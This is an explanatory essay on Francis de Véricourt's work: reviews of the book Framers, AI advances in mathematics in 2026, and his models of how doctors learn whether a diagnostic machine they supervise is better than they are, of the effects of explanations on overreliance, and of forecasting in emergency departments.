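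The cover line in Penguin's *Framers*, "A Financial Times and Economist Book of the Year", combines an outside judgment with one from a co-author's own magazine. De Véricourt's curriculum vitae lists a December 2021 *Economist* article titled *In 2021 our writers considered technology, meritocracy and the trans debate*. It sounds like a round-up of books by the magazine's staff, and if the cover line rests on that article, it is weak evidence of the book's quality.

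The most critical review came from Calum Chace, who writes about AI. His *Review of Framers* praises the phrasing and the case against closed minds, but finds that the examples don't always fit the points they should illustrate. It is unclear, for example, whether Jeff Bezos adapted an old frame or picked a new one when he ran Amazon without a profit. This matters in a book meant to teach a method, because readers who can't tell the two apart won't know which advice to follow. Chace also objects to the book's "hyper-rationalists", who supposedly want algorithms to replace human judgment. He calls them an Aunt Sally, or straw man, and says that optimists about technology want AI to free people's time for creating and imagining. He seems right about most of these optimists, though people can hand decisions to machines for convenience without believing that algorithms should replace human judgment.

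### The mathematics of 2026

Five years after the book, AI systems began to settle famous problems in mathematics. In 1946 Paul Erdős had conjectured that, however points are arranged in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that an internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians checked the proof. By July the model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture implies that a polynomial map that can be undone near every point can be undone everywhere. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is very quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

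These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that machines can only extract conclusions from data. Mathematicians had worked on the unit distance problem for eighty years, and no record of past arrangements contained the answer. Finding it required conceiving of an object that experts doubted could exist and keeping it within strict constraints, which is close to the book's description of counterfactual thinking.

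Cukier, Mayer-Schönberger and de Véricourt could best reply that in mathematics the solver starts with a finished frame. Erdős chose the question, other people agreed that it was worth decades of effort, and the rules of proof determine whether an answer is right. A government at the start of a pandemic must first decide whether it faces a medical problem, an economic one or a problem of public trust, and it may never find out whether another choice would have been better. Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger have already proposed a division of labour along these lines. According to Podbean's summary of their conversation with the podcast host Azeem Azhar, they argued that AI has no causal model of the world, so people should challenge how they frame a problem and then use AI to help carry out the solution.

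The reply is a better defense of the claim that people decide what matters than of the claim that they imagine alternatives, because hard proofs often depend on finding a new way to represent the problem, which is a kind of reframing. Pointing out that the machines learned from human mathematics doesn't help much either, since the Wright brothers also learned from earlier experimenters. The book's practical advice still holds, because people still have to choose their problems and can choose them badly. But its claim that processing power could never have produced the idea of an airplane now needs a better argument than the one in the excerpt.

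## Research and posts since 2022: can people judge the machines they supervise?

In September 2022 de Véricourt became the first holder of the Joachim Faber Chair at ESMT Berlin and academic director of the school's newly founded Institute for Deep Tech Innovation (ESMT Berlin, *Joachim Faber Chair*, 2022). His ESMT profile still listed both posts as current in August 2026.

Deep tech means products that depend on new science, such as biotechnology, new materials or artificial intelligence. The institute brings scientists together with investors and managers, but doesn't develop technology itself. It includes the Berlin site of the Creative Destruction Lab, which supports young science-based companies. In a podcast interview from about 2024, Born & Kepler's *AI, Innovation & the Future*, de Véricourt said that the usual methods for building a start-up reduce the risk that nobody wants the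 product. A deep-tech company must also find out whether its technology works, and the institute studies how best to do that. He said some companies had raised money after the institute's mentoring programme, but he couldn't yet name a unicorn, a start-up valued at $1 billion or more.

Some of de Véricourt's research has followed the institute's subject. His curriculum vitae lists a working paper on deep-tech joint ventures and a 2024 white paper with the Boston Consulting Group on biotech hubs in Germany. But his main work on AI in these years returns to a problem he raised in his January 2020 interview, that people can't learn from poor feedback.

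### A supervisor who checks only some of the answers

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) showed that someone who supervises a machine, such as a doctor reviewing its biopsy recommendations, sometimes cannot learn from experience whether the machine is the better judge. Huseyin Gurkan was also a professor at ESMT. The article appeared online in May 2023 and in print in January 2026. *Management Science* had accepted it for a special issue on people and algorithms, for which the editors chose 39 papers from 319 submissions, according to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*.

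The machine in the model is one of two types, better than the doctor or worse. The doctor knows how accurate each type would be, but has only a belief about which type the machine is. The same steps then repeat for each patient.

1. The doctor forms an opinion of whether the patient is sick, and the machine gives its own.
2. The doctor combines the two by Bayes' rule, giving the machine's answer more weight the more likely it is to be the better type.
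3. If the resulting probability of illness reaches a set level, the doctor orders a biopsy. The doctor does what is best for this patient and never orders a biopsy just to test the machine.
4. A biopsy shows whether the machine was right, and the doctor revises the belief about it. Without a biopsy, the belief stays the same.

The last step contains the verification bias, the distortion that arises when people check the truth only in cases where they acted.

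In an invented example, the better type of machine has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the worse type 70% and the doctor 80%. Each time a biopsy shows the machine was right, the odds that it is the better type rise by a factor of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. Each time a biopsy shows it was wrong, those odds fall to a third of what they were. One mistake therefore cancels a little more than four correct answers.

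In a hypothetical clinic, 10% of patients are sick and the doctor orders a biopsy once the probability of illness reaches 15%. The machine is the better of two possible types, and the doctor is confident enough to follow it. Of 1,000 patients, it flags 90 of the 100 sick ones and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so half of the biopsies find no illness. The machine would need more than four confirmations for each false alarm to keep the doctor's trust, but it gets only one. It also correctly clears 810 healthy patients, compared with 630 for the worse type, but the doctor gives it no credit for them because none of them has a biopsy.

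Once the belief falls below 82%, the doctor orders a biopsy only if both opinions point to illness. Below 8%, the doctor ignores the machine and acts on the human opinion alone. Some patients whom the machine had cleared then get biopsies, which show when the machine was right, and trust recovers. The belief rises and falls in this way forever, so the doctor never permanently abandons the better machine but keeps overruling it.

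The opposite mistake can happen in a clinic where 70% of patients are sick and the doctor orders a biopsy when the chance of disease reaches 70%. Here the doctor follows the machine when more than 50% sure that it is better. In this example, the machine is the worse type. Of 1,000 patients, it flags 490 of the 700 sick ones and 90 of the 300 healthy ones. Biopsies confirm more than five of its flags for each false alarm, so the doctor's trust tends to grow, while the 210 sick patients it missed go home unchecked. A doctor who starts out 80% sure that the machine is better has at least a one-in-three chance of becoming certain of it in the long run. If early false alarms push that belief below 50%, the doctor goes back to relying on human judgment, and biopsies start to reveal the machine's misses.

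The base rate at which trust in a machine that the doctor follows neither grows nor shrinks on average is the p that solves

p · a · ln(0.9/0.7) = (1 − p) · f · ln(0.3/0.1)

where a is the sensitivity of the machine actually in use and f its false-positive rate. The left side is the average gain from confirmations and the right side the average loss from false alarms. The solution is about 0.33 for the better machine and 0.65 for the worse one. De Véricourt and Gurkan proved that doubt about a better machine never ends at or below the first value, and that a worse machine may win full trust above the second. At base rates between the two, the doctor always learns the truth. The proofs require that a doctor who knew the machine's type would always side with the more accurate party in a disagreement, which is true in both clinics.

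A doctor who can overrule the machine never becomes certain that a better machine is worse, because a doctor who distrusts it orders biopsies that check its negative answers too. If the first clinic forbade its doctor to overrule the machine, the doctor would eventually become certain that the better machine was worse.

De Véricourt and Gurkan also considered two types of machine whose strengths complement the doctor's. With the first type, the doctor should act only when both opinions point to illness. With the second, the doctor should act when either does. The doctor can again become certain that the machine is the wrong type, and this always happens if the machine is the second type and the condition is rare enough.

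### Doubt without prejudice

When people overrule a good algorithm, researchers often blame algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. The doctor in the model doesn't have this aversion. De Véricourt said in ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023) that mistrust "may not be the sole reason" why people keep overriding algorithms. Someone who sees only that people overrule an algorithm can't tell whether aversion is the cause.

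An extension adds mistrust by letting the doctor count the machine's mistakes more heavily than Bayes' rule allows. In the clinic with few sick patients, the doctor's doubt never ends if mistakes get less than about twice their proper weight. Above that, the doctor rejects the better machine for good. In the clinic with many sick patients, about 25% extra weight is enough to ensure that the doctor never fully trusts the worse machine. Some mistrust can therefore protect patients, and a campaign to make staff more trusting could do harm. In the second clinic, trust keeps the doctor from seeing the machine's misses, although the press release describes trust in a machine's ability as key to learning how to use it.

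The doctor in the model also overlooks evidence from unverified cases. In the first clinic the better machine would flag 18% of patients and the worse one 34%, so anyone who counted the flags could soon tell which machine it was without a single biopsy. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove in their appendix that a doctor who draws every such inference always learns the truth. Giving this evidence only part of its proper weight can also be enough. With the numbers above, the doctor has to give it about 43% of that weight in the first clinic and about 21% in the second. The article is purely theoretical and does not measure how much weight real doctors give this evidence.

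The appendix also shows that the doctor learns the truth if the outcome of every case becomes known. Tests with known answers meet this condition, as in a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. Because every case had a known diagnosis, the researchers could count missed illnesses as well as false alarms.

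Clinics rarely have such a record. They can't order biopsies for healthy-looking people just to evaluate a machine, and another hospital may discover a missed illness months later. In the model, outside evidence also loses its influence over time. If a study like Microsoft's made the doctor in the first clinic 99% sure that the machine was better, that confidence would still fall below 82% after about 50 patients on average. This is an argument for hospitals to use complete tests to decide whether to adopt a machine, instead of leaving each doctor to judge it from the biopsies that happen to follow.

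### Do explanations help?

A machine that explains its recommendations might give its supervisor another way to judge it. *Beyond the Black Box*, by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, examines this with a model that again uses rational inattention. The article is probably from 2025 or 2026, since its *Management Science* submission number dates from 2024 and de Véricourt's CV from about that year still lists the project as work in progress.

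Unlike the machine in the three researchers' earlier paper, this one can be wrong. A high-quality machine's flag is always right, and a low-quality machine's flag carries no information. If the doctor's trust, the probability that a flag comes from a high-quality machine, is t, then a flagged patient is sick with probability

t + (1 − t) × base rate

With a base rate of 30% and trust of 50%, the probability of illness is 65%. An explanation changes the trust, t. In this example, a strong explanation looks convincing for half of the flagged patients, which raises trust to 93% and the probability of illness to 95%. For the other half it looks poor, so trust falls to 7% and the probability to 35%. A weak explanation moves the probability only to 75% or 55%. As in the earlier paper, the doctor studies a patient only while the probability lies between two limits, here 20% and 80%. For 200 flagged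 patients, this simplified version gives the following results.

| | Wrong flags followed (overreliance) | Right flags rejected (underreliance) | Total attention, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 | 10 | 42 |
| Weak explanation | 30 | 10 | 36 |
| Strong explanation | 10 | 15 | 21 |

The weak explanation never takes the doctor past a limit, so it saves some work without changing the decisions. The strong one settles half of the cases at once, with few errors. In the other half, it makes the doctor more sceptical, so the doctor rejects more flags, including some that are right. Total errors fall from 40 to 25, but underreliance rises. *Beyond the Black Box* reports these effects for low and high levels of explainability. They are relatively larger when time is short or the stakes are low, presumably because the doctor then settles for less certainty and an explanation can more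 easily take the doctor past a limit.

Strong explanations can increase the effort a decision takes. Suppose a hurried doctor studies a patient only when the probability of illness is between 40% and 60%. If the doctor trusts the machine only 10%, a flagged patient's probability of illness is 37%, and the doctor dismisses the flag without studying the patient. If an explanation raises trust to 25%, the probability becomes 47.5%, and the doctor has to study the patient. Boyacı and colleagues found that explanations can add to the burden when people need them most, which is when they are short of time, the task is complex and they doubt the machine.

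An experiment on overreliance gave less favourable results. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices online with the help of AI, and showed only some of them which features had led to each recommendation. The explanations directly reduced how often consulting the AI did harm. But they also made people think the AI more competent and hold it more responsible for the result, and both of these perceptions increased harmful consultations. The explanations had no comparable effect on helpful consultations.

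The direct effect fits the model, but the rise in trust doesn't. In the model, convincing and poor explanations balance out, so average trust stays at 50% however good the explanations are. Matschak and colleagues' participants seem to have taken the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of quality. The evidence that explanations act through trust and responsibility is weaker than the evidence for the effect of explanations themselves, because the researchers assigned explanations to participants but could only measure trust and responsibility. Still, a designer relying on the model alone would probably expect explanations to protect against overreliance more than they do.

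Explanations may also affect what people learn over time. In *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, 288 participants predicted house prices with the help of a model. Transparent models, especially those that used few features, improved the predictions participants later made on their own. Black-box models and more complicated transparent ones were better for learning how much weight to give the AI's advice.

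### Forecasts for an emergency department

De Véricourt has also worked on improving machine predictions. Many machine-learning programs predict a single number, such as a wait of 40 minutes, but a hospital planning its staffing also needs to know how likely a much longer wait is. *Boosted Generalized Normal Distributions* (Gürlek, de Véricourt and Lee, 2024) presents a method that forecasts how likely each possible outcome is.

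The method uses queueing research to choose the general shape of the distribution, exponential for waiting times and log-normal for the time from getting a bed to leaving the department. It then uses machine learning to estimate the centre and spread from details such as a patient's complaint and time of arrival. For instance, if the wait has an exponential distribution with a mean of 40 minutes, the patient has a 22% chance of waiting more than an hour and a 5% chance of waiting more than two.

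Gürlek and colleagues fitted the method to one year of records from a large American emergency department and tested it on the next year's. Its forecast errors were 6.1% lower for waiting times and 8.8% lower for service times than those of a standard machine-learning method that assumes no particular shape. A simple statistical model with the right shapes and no machine learning also beat the standard method, by 2.5% for waiting times and 7.0% for service times, so most of the gain for service times came from knowing the shape.

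This is better support for the practical side of *Framers* than the book's Wright brothers example, because people chose the structure, the machine filled it in, and the benefit could be measured. It doesn't rule out that a machine could have found the structure itself. The paper also estimates that the better forecasts would raise patient satisfaction by 9.4% and cut deaths among heart-attack patients by 4.1%. These figures come from further analysis rather than a hospital trial of the forecasts, so they are much less certain than the gains in accuracy.

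### Public views since 2023

De Véricourt made his fullest public comments on generative AI in his podcast interview with Born & Kepler. He said he uses ChatGPT every day to write and translate, and in research to pick out the themes in conversations between investors and start-ups. He expected most companies to see the largest immediate gains in repetitive tasks with plenty of data and stable conditions. He thought that AI would eliminate some work, such as routine translation, but create more jobs overall. He said governments should help those who lose out, partly because neglecting them feeds populism.

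He was most excited about AI as a source of new ideas. His example was halicin, a molecule that MIT researchers found using a program trained to identify substances that kill bacteria. The program's output didn't include an explanation, and scientists then discovered that halicin disrupts the way bacteria process energy. He now hoped for machines that surprise people "in a meaningful way", a more generous view than in 2020, when he had stressed how closely machines depend on their data. But he still held that any new idea from a machine must already be somewhere in its training data, and that only people can build a mental model that goes far beyond it, as Einstein did. The mathematical results of 2026, which came after the interview, make that view harder to defend.

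He used the same limit to dismiss the fear that machines will take over. "I don't believe in the terminator story", he said, though he allowed that someone might one day develop a different kind of machine. This is a weak argument about risk, even if he is right about creativity. A machine could do serious harm without inventing anything if people trusted it with decisions it gets wrong. His own model with Gurkan describes one way such trust might develop.

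He seems to have said little in public about regulating AI. When the podcast's host asked what European politicians should do about the coming changes in work, de Véricourt said they should first "wake up", because Europe had missed both the internet and AI revolutions. He blamed investors' fear of risk and the prestige of academic careers, which keeps scientists from founding companies. His press appearances in 2023 and 2024 dealt mostly with the same subject. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* (Cohen, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a statement with about forty authors, including de Véricourt, argues that the benefits of AI in supply chains depend on combining it with the established principles of operations management. It also argues that the field should help make the supply chains behind AI sustainable, resilient and fair.
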